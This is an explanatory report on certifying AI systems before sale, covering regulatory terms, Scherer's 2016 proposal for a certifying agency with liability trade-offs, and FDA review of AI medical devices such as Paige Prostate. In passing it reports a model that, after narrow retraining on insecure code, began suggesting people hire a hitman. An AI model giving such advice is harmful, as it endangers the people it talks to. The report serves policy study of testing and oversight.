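# Certifying AI systems before they are sold or released: what regulators test and what developers must disclose

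## What it means to certify an AI system before sale

Pre-market certification requires a developer to put a product through a review before selling or releasing it, or pay a penalty for skipping the review. Aircraft makers and drug companies have followed such rules for decades, and governments are now extending the idea, unevenly, to artificial intelligence. The European Union has written a review into its AI Act, and China requires tests of chatbots before public launch. In the United States, Congress had passed no AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The AI safety accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump that September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

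### The terms

The vocabulary comes from older industries, and people writing about AI often mix it up.

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets published criteria, made by an agency or a body it recognises, independent of the maker. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, give the example of ENERGY STAR, a label for energy-saving products. The Environmental Protection Agency runs the label and relies on independent certifiers to confirm that products qualify. Shops may still sell refrigerators without the label. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps consider that enough where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the seller and remove the product from the market.

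Licensing, or approval, means that nobody may sell or release a product without permission. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes licences from certifications in occupations, where the law requires a licence to do the work but does not require a certification. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time). A regulator would have to approve a model, based on evidence from safety experiments, before the firm could market it. Certification and licensing overlap in practice, because a certificate becomes a licence once the law forbids sale without one. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, forbids the sale of radio transmitters without a certificate from a private body it has approved.

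Registration is less demanding than certification. A person or product must be on record with a government agency to take part legally in a market, as a car must be before it goes on the road. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes registration for frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data it was trained on, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but the model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration, which gives registration some of the force of a licence.

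An audit is an independent, documented examination of records against set requirements, like the yearly audit of a company's accounts. It often examines the organisation, so a developer could pass an audit of its safety procedures even if the auditor had never run the model. Audits are prominent in the American debate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group that AP quotes, wants them to be mandatory for every frontier developer.

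*Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses the term broadly for every way of showing that something meets its requirements, from a laboratory test to the regular check of a fire extinguisher. In EU law, and so in most writing about AI, the term means only the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets legal requirements before placing it on the market. The CE mark on a toy is the visible result. Manufacturers may carry out the procedure themselves for many products, so a product can go through conformity assessment without receiving a certificate.

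### Five questions for any regime

Carnahan and Phelps treat these activities as connected steps: setting requirements, examining the product against them, issuing a statement based on the evidence, and later checking that the statement still holds. Regimes differ in who carries out each step and in the legal consequences of the result. They can be compared by asking five questions.

1. Who tests, and where? The developer may run the tests under the agency's rules, or a private laboratory or the agency itself may do so. They may work on the developer's computers, on a public road, or in a closed environment, meaning a test setting from which the system's actions cannot affect anything outside.
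2. What are the criteria? Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure that the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker, while a design standard may insist on copper of a certain gauge. They favour performance standards, which leave more room for innovation. They also warn against partial ones: a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord and omits its heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe.
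3. What must the developer disclose, and to whom? The answer can be anything from a summary of test results to the complete system, and the regulator may publish what it receives or keep it confidential.
4. What happens without a certificate? Sale may be a crime. The developer may merely lose a label, or face heavier damages in court if something goes wrong.
5. What happens when the system changes? For radio transmitters, the private certifiers must keep taking samples from suppliers or the market, check them against the requirements and report to the commission every year.

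Certification works for transmitters because the device sold should be the same as the device that passed. Most of the difficulty in certifying AI systems arises because the version sold may differ from the version tested.

### Why learned systems strain the procedure

Conventional software consists of source code, rules that human programmers have written down. Hadfield's example is an aircraft's autopilot, which is highly complex, but engineers can predict what it will do and trace a failure to code that a person wrote. A modern AI model has source code too, but that code mostly sets out how to train and run the model. The model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as numbers that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network and so determine how an input turns into an output.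 A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them by trial and error until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Hadfield says the result is software with hundreds of billions of steps that people cannot currently interpret.

An inspector who obtains a chatbot's source code will learn little about what the chatbot will say. Certifiers therefore have to rely mostly on testing, but testers can only try the situations they think of. Hadfield mentions a worrying example for test designers, in which a publicly available model was further trained on examples of insecure computer code and also began suggesting that people unhappy with their spouses hire a hitman. Checking only the model's programming would not have revealed this.

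How much testers can learn depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Hadfield considers an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot will encourage users to harm themselves. The auditor can send it prompts and read the replies, but cannot learn how often real users send such prompts or which filters contributed to a safe answer. The auditor also cannot easily confirm that the company has left the model unchanged since the test, or even which of its models answered a given prompt. Cars are easier to test in this respect because a regulator can buy one and crash-test it.

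White-box access also lets testers examine the weights, the code and the model's internal activity. They still cannot understand the model just by reading its weights, but they can run better experiments, such as switching off a filter, recording what happens inside the network, or retraining the model to see which abilities emerge. However, this access exposes the weights, the developer's most valuable asset, to outsiders. Nearly all the frontier AI frameworks that CSIS compared contain measures to protect weights against unauthorised access.

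The second strain concerns the criteria. Regulators usually test a product for its intended purpose, the use for which the developer offers it. If a program sorts tumours into malignant and benign, a regulator can measure how often it errs. A general-purpose model can be used to draft contracts, write software and comfort lonely people, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that customers will build on it. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. But an inspector can measure voltage, and no one has an equivalent short list of quantities to measure for a language model. Hadfield stresses that drug developers can draw on established science to decide which risks to look for and how to run trials, whereas red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, is still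 largely improvised.

*Certified Safe* offers a way around this, borrowed from the certification of aircraft designs. While a model is still in training, the regulator and the developer would negotiate a list of requirements to replace the intended purpose, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its main unsolved problems include writing a list that is both specific and comprehensive enough, and devising reliable experiments.

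The pace of change is another difficulty. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. By November it had released Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. A 1962 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to reject a new drug, and a review of that length would have taken up most of the time between the two releases. Smaller updates can follow within weeks. One answer is to repeat the review only after important changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced by two members of Congress in November 2026, that would do so after "substantial modifications". But it can be hard to judge which modifications are substantial. The model that gave the hitman advice had been retrained only narrowly, and its developer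 might have sincerely called the change minor.

### Why review before sale at all, and what it costs

The usual argument for requiring certification before sale is historical. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but not the toxicity, and the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. A quarter of a century later, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which proved to cause birth defects. This history is good evidence for requiring certification where a known test would have caught the danger, but weaker evidence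 for requiring it for AI, where the tests themselves are in dispute.

Without certification before sale, the law mostly acts through the courts, after somebody has been harmed. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Under strict liability, she need only prove that the robot caused the injury. Under negligence, she must also prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because it skipped a test that a careful firm would have run. Either rule gives companies a reason to be careful in advance. But the evidence of carelessness would be in the company's own files, and Hadfield points out that outsiders know little about frontier models beyond what developers choose to disclose. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is largest.

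Few current American proposals treat lawsuits and prior review as alternatives. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a legal duty of care with a power to stop releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory testing that would leave companies open to lawsuits even when they comply (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). His support deserves some caution, since a large developer can afford reviews that might keep a small rival out of the market.

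Besides creating that barrier to newcomers, review before sale can delay products that may turn out to be safe, which hurts users as well as sellers. The US government caused a similar delay in June 2026, outside any certification regime, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Reviewers may also mistakenly approve a dangerous system, making buyers less wary of it, or hold back a useful one. The people hurt by a bad approval can often be found and counted, while those who would have gained from a rejected product seldom know it, so an agency that fears blame will tend to refuse too much. Deadlines make wrong approvals more likely. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe product, and the November 2026 bill would give government reviewers 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If they missed the deadline, the developer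 could release the model. That rule protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, but it also lets through the models that reviewers found hardest to assess. Under Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal for a certifying agency, a wrong refusal would do less damage because an uncertified system would stay legal, though its maker would face strict liability for the harm it caused.

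## Scherer's 2016 proposal for a certifying agency

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practising attorney, proposed an American agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. At the time, almost the only American laws specifically about AI were a few state statutes on driverless cars and drones. The article outlines his proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, in about five pages. Congress has not enacted it.

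### Why he left out a ban

A ban works when the regulator can find the people it applies to. Scherer thought this would be harder for AI than for the dangerous industries of the twentieth century. A nuclear plant needs land, money and workers on site, but programmers can contribute to an AI project from a dorm room, without knowing one another or what other people will build with their code. On one day in April 2015, users in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. A company that disliked its own country's rules could also move its research abroad.

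Scherer expected the most important systems to come from large companies, because computing power and skilled staff are expensive. That has been true of frontier models so far. He wanted to push these companies towards safety without giving an agency the power to stop a useful technology.

Scherer gave each branch of government the job he thought it did best. Elected legislators would set the aims, since how much risk the public should accept is a question of values. Courts would decide who pays for a particular accident, because trials are good at establishing what happened in a single case. Specialists at the agency would judge whether a technology as a whole is safe, because courts see only the cases that lawyers choose to bring, and nobody sues over a financial program that made one bad investment but earned its client money overall.

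### From statute to certificate

The Act's stated purpose would be to deter developers from building AI that is unsafe, insecure, beyond human control or at odds with human interests, and to encourage beneficial AI without these faults. It would create an independent agency with two parts. A Board of Governors, appointed by the executive with the legislature's approval, would write the rules and hold public hearings on them. A separate certification staff would judge individual systems.

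A developer who wanted a certificate would first test the system under rules designed to keep the tests in a closed environment. Scherer suggested that the board might, for example, forbid testing on networked computers, on systems above a set level of computing power, or on robots and other systems that can handle physical objects, including through a 3-D printer. These restrictions would be hard to apply to a model that runs on a network of computers in a data centre. The board could amend the testing rules immediately, then take public comments and vote on whether to ratify the change. Other rules would need several months' notice before a vote.

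After the tests, the developer would apply for certification and disclose all technical information about the product. Scherer lists four items:

1. the complete source code;
2. a description of every hardware and software environment in which the developer tested the system;
3. how the system performed in those environments;
4. any other information that bears on its safety.

The list does not mention weights, so the developer of a modern model would have to disclose most of the relevant information under the fourth item. Scherer also leaves open whether the agency would keep the material secret, which any company handing over its complete source code would want to know.

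The agency would then test the system in-house, so it would not rely solely on the developer's results. Its staff would judge the system against standards the board had already published. Scherer suggests these could cover, for example, the risk of physical harm, goal alignment (whether the system pursues what people want it to pursue) and mechanisms for ensuring human control. He sets no thresholds, so the board would have to decide, for instance, whether to tolerate one injury a year per thousand machines or one per million.

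The agency could certify a system only for certain settings, or only for use with certain safety procedures. If it had certified a system for driving cars and the maker wanted to use it in aircraft, the second review could be faster.

Under Scherer's proposal, developers who followed the testing rules would not face strict liability for harm that occurred during the tests. Programs already in commercial use twelve months before the Act's passage would be presumptively exempt, to avoid upsetting firms and customers who had relied on the old law, but the agency could set up a separate review for existing systems that seemed dangerous. Scherer does not say whether a program would lose its exemption when its maker updated it, so the exemption for software that changes every few weeks could last a month or indefinitely.

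### The liability bargain

Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face greater liability for harm. A person hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the system was uncertified, every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly liable. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of those companies, which could then seek the others' shares from them.

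If an uncertified warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand, joint and several liability would let the worker claim full damages from the dealer that sold it, even if the fault lay in software the dealer had never seen. Dealers would therefore have a good reason to ask for a certificate before stocking the robot. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) argues that joint and several liability does not sufficiently resolve uncertainty about causes when a system has many operators. The worker would not have to work out which company was to blame, but the companies would still have to settle that among themselves.

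Scherer also proposes a fund for people hurt by certified systems, run by the agency and financed by its fees or by Congress. If all the companies involved are insolvent, a victim who has won a negligence suit could claim the unpaid remainder from the fund. After every successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would have to publish a report, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after aviation accidents.

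How much a certificate reduces a developer's liability depends on how courts would otherwise treat AI. Scherer notes that they might see it as a product, which could bring strict liability, or as a service, which could bring negligence. The question was still open in 2025, when *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argued that some form of tort liability almost certainly already covers frontier developers for at least some harms, but that courts or legislatures have yet to settle the specifics. If a court would have applied negligence anyway, a certificate gives the developer no new protection, and the Act only penalizes developers who skip the review.

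### What a certificate is worth: an illustration

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a machine that has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. Without a certificate, the company is strictly liable and bears all of it. With a certificate, it pays only when victims can prove negligence. If they can do so a quarter of the time, its expected cost falls to $50,000 a year. The certificate is therefore worth up to $150,000 a year, and the company gains by applying if testing, disclosure and any redesign cost less than that.

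Victims bear the $150,000 that the company saves, because the fund pays only people who have won a negligence suit. Scherer intends the Act partly to compensate victims, but his own account of learning systems suggests that they would often lose these suits. He describes C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples and found, contrary to prevailing medical opinion, that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the tumour cells did. Such a program can also surprise its makers in harmful ways, and a court may hesitate to call a developer careless for failing to foresee what nobody foresaw. The assumption that victims win one case in four may therefore be too optimistic. If negligence is harder to prove, more companies will want certificates and injured people will recover less.

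The public may get safer machines in return. If the review led the company to halve the yearly risk to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall to $100,000. But victims would still bear $75,000 of that, compared with nothing under strict liability.

Now suppose the harm is much rarer and larger, and a company worth $500 million has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm rises to $500,000 a year, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so strict liability costs it on average 0.01% of $500 million, or $50,000 a year, a tenth of the expected harm. The table compares the two companies, assuming that nobody else can pay and that victims of a certified system prove negligence a quarter of the time.

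| Expected amount per year | 1% chance of $20m harm | 0.01% chance of $5bn harm, company worth $500m |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Company pays without a certificate | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Company pays with a certificate | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Value of the certificate to the company | $150,000 | $37,500 |
| Victims recover without a certificate | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Victims recover with a certificate | $50,000 | $125,000, mostly from the fund |

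The maker of the more dangerous machine has a quarter as much incentive to apply. A thorough review of such a system would almost certainly cost more than $37,500 a year, so the company would skip it. Yet a certificate would help victims most in this case, since it would give them access to the fund. Scherer says the fund must be large enough to meet the claims the agency anticipates. That is reasonable when accidents are small and regular, but here a single successful claim would require $4.5 billion.

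Joint and several liability partly solves this problem. If a hospital chain worth $50 billion operated the uncertified machine, victims could collect the full $5 billion from the chain, so it would probably refuse to buy a machine without a certificate. The problem remains when a small developer runs its system itself or sells it directly to the public. It also limits strict liability in general, including in the model bill for frontier developers by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk.

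Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentions as an alternative to his Act, would address the problem more directly. If the company had to insure itself for the full $5 billion, its premiums would reflect the whole $500,000 of expected harm, or $125,000 with a certificate, so the certificate would be worth up to $375,000 a year. The company would have to find insurers willing to cover $5 billion. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to sell policies for AI liability, but warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard, in which a company may take less care because someone else pays for its mistakes. Scherer's fund carries less of this risk, because it pays only once the companies involved are insolvent.

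### When the product changes

Scherer wanted customers to receive the same system that the agency had certified. A maker could lose its liability protection if it sold the system to a distributor or retailer without a licence agreement forbidding them to modify it. New versions would go through a faster review, perhaps modelled on the FDA's shortened procedure for generic drugs. That comparison is weak because a new version of an AI system, unlike a generic drug, is supposed to behave differently from the approved product, and the agency would need to examine the differences.

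Scherer expected many lawsuits to involve disputes over whether the product was still the certified version. Before the trial, the court would hold a hearing to decide whether the system matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, when it had stopped matching. For example, a maker might sell a certified delivery robot to a distributor, which alters the software to make the robot faster. A hospital then buys the robot, and it knocks over a patient. The patient would have to prove that the maker was negligent, but the distributor and the hospital would be strictly liable because they sold or used the robot after it was altered. Under the AI LEAD Act, a later bill in Congress, companies that deploy an AI system could also be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, though they could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to Stone in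 *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

Such a hearing works if somebody changed the system at an identifiable moment. But as Scherer points out, a learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after sale. If the hospital's robot gradually learned to take corners faster, the court would have no alteration to find. It might treat the learning as part of the certified design, and the certificate would cover behaviour the agency had never seen. Or it might treat the learning as a departure from that design, and every learning system would lose its protection soon after sale.

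### What counts as AI

A company needs to know whether its product is AI before it can decide whether to apply for certification, but Scherer found no definition that a regulator could use. For his own purposes, he defined AI as any machine capable of tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them, and he admitted that this was circular. What the definition covers also changes over time. Scherer quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". For example, people considered chess a mark of intelligence until computers played it well.

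Scherer found the usual alternative definitions of AI no better. Defining AI as machines that pursue goals arguably includes a machine that stamps metal, which has an obvious goal. Defining it as machines that act rationally includes the computer opponent in a video game but excludes a system that is dangerous because it behaves erratically.

Scherer proposed that the agency's board define artificial intelligence and review the definition periodically. Congress would have to ratify the definition, because it determines how far the agency's power extends. This requirement would prevent the agency from expanding its own jurisdiction, but any update would have to wait for Congress to approve it.

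Because Scherer chose liability over a ban, defining AI too broadly would do less harm. If the definition accidentally included chess programs, strict liability would cost their makers almost nothing, since the programs hurt nobody. A licensing law with the same definition would keep new chess programs off the market until somebody approved them. Too narrow a definition would do more damage, because a dangerous system outside it would escape both the review and strict liability. The board should therefore err on the broad side, up to a point. According to Stone, the AI LEAD Act's definition includes software that uses algorithms to make decisions or assist in them. Read literally, that covers anti-lock brakes. If Scherer's agency adopted it, makers of ordinary machinery would have to choose between strict liability and a very long wait for certification.

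The new agency would also overlap with existing ones. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, notes that lawmakers would have to define a new AI agency's jurisdiction and probably transfer some work from other agencies or arrange for them to collaborate. The FDA, for example, has already issued guidance on AI in medical devices. Without a transfer or collaboration, the maker of a surgical robot might need both FDA approval and a certificate from Scherer's agency.

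### Who would judge, and who would apply

Scherer doubted that the agency could hire the people it needed. When a technology is new, the only people able to assess its risks may be the researchers developing it, and companies can pay them more than the government can. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. He asked whether even extensive experience with computer vision would qualify someone to assess programs that process language. In a reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher added that staff might move back and forth between the agency and the industry.

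A shortage of expertise would matter more under Scherer's proposal than under a voluntary label such as ENERGY STAR. If the agency mistakenly certified a dangerous robot, it would reassure buyers and also take away injured people's right to sue under strict liability.

Danaher called the plan clever but thought that Scherer had forgotten two problems from the first half of his own article. If AI systems can act in ways their designers did not anticipate, the agency's staff can hardly certify them as safe. This objection is strong against any certificate that promises safety in general, but weaker against the limited certificates that Scherer allows. For example, certifiers can establish that a delivery robot stopped for pedestrians in ten thousand trials at walking pace without predicting everything else it might do. For a general-purpose model, the objection will probably hold until testing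 methods improve.

Danaher also objected that some developers would be out of reach. Joint and several liability gives everyone in a commercial chain a reason to seek certification, but volunteers who post a free program online may not be trying to sell anything, and they probably have little money for a victim to collect. A company that built their program into a product would still be liable, so the gap mostly concerns systems that people run for themselves. Strict liability also requires victims to show that the system caused their injury. That is easy with a robot but much harder with a chatbot whose advice was one of several influences.

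Some companies might apply for the sake of their reputation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper on AI certification, notes that companies may try harder to meet ethical standards if a certificate lets them show this to customers who care about it. This is more likely to influence a company that sells to hospitals than one that offers a free app.

Critics of regulation think such plans go too far. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Scherer's Act among proposed AI laws and agencies. He argues instead for voluntary standards, backed by existing consumer protection law, product recalls and lawsuits when developers break their promises. R Street, the think tank that published his study, has objected to making innovations go through a "convoluted and costly certification process" before they reach the market.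 Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't apply to Scherer's plan, because companies may sell uncertified systems. But he acknowledges elsewhere in the article that some companies might abandon an industry if courts applied strict liability to it. A start-up that could afford neither the review nor the insurance would gain little from being allowed to sell an uncertified system.

Scherer presented the Act as a way to start a conversation and described several alternatives that he considered at least as plausible. The government might subsidise research on AI safety and let courts penalise developers who ignored the results. It might make developers publish their code so that the public could look for dangers. Or, like the FDA, it might forbid the sale of a product until it had passed several phases of testing. He thought this might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk. Danaher agreed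 that people who fear an existential threat from AI would find the certification plan inadequate, though he thought it would probably be better than nothing.

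## Medical devices: how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews AI

Scherer mentioned the FDA as a model for a stricter law than the one he proposed, because the agency can keep a product off the market. It has reviewed medical devices since 1976, and in 1995 it approved a device that used neural networks to read cervical smears. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

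Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the maker's legal duty depends on what it claims the software is for. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program for finding tumours, but not to sell similar image recognition for sorting holiday photographs.

### Three routes to market

About 96% or 97% of AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a similar device already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In its clearance letters, the FDA refers to predicates sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments,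 and to devices it has since moved to a lower risk class.

Showing equivalence is easier than showing safety and effectiveness from scratch. Each cleared device can also serve as the predicate for the next, so a device several clearances later may have little in common with any that was tested on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the route does not require prospective testing, in which a company enrols patients and follows what happens to them.

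A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in Class III, the highest of three risk classes, even if its risk is low. Its maker can then ask the FDA to move it to a lower class through a De Novo request. The FDA agrees if the rules for all devices, plus any special controls it writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Competitors can then use the device as a predicate. About 2% or 3% of AI devices take this route.

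Fewer than 1% of AI medical devices go through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. For this route, makers must prove that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

### One device through review

Paige Prostate is a program that helps pathologists find cancer in scanned slides of prostate tissue. It had no predicate, so its maker, Paige.AI, submitted a De Novo request, which the FDA granted in 2021. The public record of the decision is the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*. Innolitics, a medical-software firm that has republished the document, says the review took 264 days.

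The agency authorised a narrow use. The pathologist examines the slide and forms an opinion before turning on the software. If the software classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks the one spot most likely to be cancer. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis. The authorisation covers only images from one model of scanner, viewed in one program.

Paige.AI trained the software on 33,543 slide images and tested it on slides from other patients. Two samples from the same man may look alike, so a program tested on patients from its training data could score well by recognising their tissue. For the main test the company collected 847 slides, then dropped 119 that came from patients it had already counted.

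Paige Prostate caught 294 of 311 cancer slides, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and correctly passed 392 of 417 benign slides, a specificity of 94.0%. A cancer slide counted as caught only if the software also marked the right spot. In 8 of the 17 misses, it correctly classified the slide as cancerous but marked the wrong place. The test was harder than ordinary work because about half of the cancer slides had tumours no more than half a millimetre across.

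| Who read the slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, all 728 slides | 94.5% (91.4–96.6) | 94.0% (91.3–95.9) |
| Software alone, slides from the company's main site | 94.1% (88.8–97.0) | 96.7% (93.0–98.5) |
| Software alone, slides from 217 other sites | 94.9% (90.5–97.3) | 91.9% (87.7–94.7) |
| 16 pathologists without the software, 527 slides | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| The same pathologists with the software | 96.8% | 89.5% |

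The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If Paige.AI repeated the study many times with new slides, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate. The last two rows come from a separate study with different slides and scoring, so they don't show whether the software beats a pathologist.

The software raised false alarms more often on slides from outside sites, a problem that a company testing only on its own slides would have missed. On 1,000 benign slides, it would raise about 33 false alarms at the main site's rate and about 81 at the outside sites' rate. The FDA blamed blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts, and suggested that the outside sites had more varied patients and prepared their slides differently.

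Accuracy is harder to check in small subgroups. Only 26 of the 311 cancer slides came from Black patients, so a single error would change the software's sensitivity for them by almost four percentage points. The same problem arose with ArteraAI Prostate, a later program that estimates a patient's risk that prostate cancer will spread within ten years. Among patients it classed as low risk, the estimated risk was 9.0% for African Americans and 2.9% for everyone else. The study included only 72 African American patients, and the FDA authorised the device with a note that doctors should take the small number into account.

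The study with pathologists matters most because the software is meant to assist a doctor. Sixteen pathologists read each slide alone and then immediately read it again with the software's result. Their average sensitivity rose by 7.3 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). One generalist gained 24 points, while one specialist gained 0.6. The change in specificity was too small to distinguish from chance.

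The gain may overstate the benefit to patients. The pathologists may have caught some cancers because they looked twice. "Defer for more information" counted as a correct answer on a cancer slide, and most of the improvement came from pathologists who moved from "no cancer" to "defer". The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially lower than 7.3%. Pathologists in practice can order extra stains, and a patient usually has 12 to 14 samples taken, so a doctor who misses cancer in one may find it in another.

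In its order, the FDA placed Paige Prostate and substantially equivalent devices in Class II, the moderate-risk class, and set special controls for all of them. Makers must train the software on slides as varied as those it will be used on, test it with several scanners and operators, and warn users of situations in which it may fail. The controls set no minimum sensitivity. They require performance to be "acceptable, as determined by FDA", so a competitor cannot know in advance whether 90% sensitivity would be enough.

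### What the maker hands over

Scherer wanted the agency he proposed to receive the complete source code and test the system in-house. The FDA mostly judges studies that the maker has run. Paige.AI submitted a description of the software, an analysis of what could go wrong, design specifications, test procedures with pass and fail criteria, a version history and a cybersecurity file. It did not list source code, which the FDA does not routinely collect. Reviewers can ask for more information, and inspectors can examine design records at the maker's premises, so the agency could probably see the code if it had a reason to. Trade-secret law limits what it could publish.

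The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers describe the model and how they developed it, where the data came from, and how they validated the model on separate data. It also recommends that they describe the user interface and explain how they will monitor performance after sale. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, highlights the document's advice on reducing bias and on labels that plainly state what the software cannot do.

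This guidance is still a draft, and the FDA's website marked it "not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA's device centre has put the final version on the B-list of its agenda, which covers documents it will issue if resources permit. Even the final version would not bind makers, unlike the special controls for Paige Prostate, which are regulations.

### Approving updates in advance

Scherer could not say what should happen to a certificate when a system keeps learning after sale. Paige.AI avoided the problem by locking its software at version 2.1.501, so it does not learn from hospitals' slides. A locked program improves only when its maker changes it, and the maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

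A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get some of those changes approved in advance. The maker describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can release the updates the plan covers without applying again.

ArteraAI Prostate has such a plan. The FDA authorised the product for use with one scanner, and the plan lets the company qualify other cleared scanners itself. Images from another scanner may differ in colour or sharpness and so change a patient's score. Before the company adds a scanner, a plan of this kind might require it to scan the same slides on both machines and show that patients almost never move between risk groups.

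The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It published final guidance on them in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and another final version in August 2025. The plans suit changes a maker can foresee and test for, so they are less useful when a maker doesn't know what its next model will be able to do.

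### Recalls and missing trials

To check how well the regime works, Lee and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one recall. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. The researchers also read the FDA's public summaries to see whether each maker had reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data, or no clinical validation.

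Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also have more machines in use and so hear about more faults.

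About 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem because many AI devices were new in 2024, and a device cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Most of the AI devices, 96.6%, went their first year without a recall. The evidence on validation is stronger, but it depends on what companies reported, so a maker that left a trial out of its public summary would count as having run none.

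*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) examined 903 devices and also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the two studies must have covered many of the same devices. The paper also estimated a higher rate of recall for devices that people had used incorrectly, although the range of plausible values was very wide. Testing the software alone would not detect incorrect use.

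Neither study proves that a trial would have prevented the recalls, since a company that skips trials may be careless in other ways. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would give patients the device sooner, but before anyone knew how well it worked.

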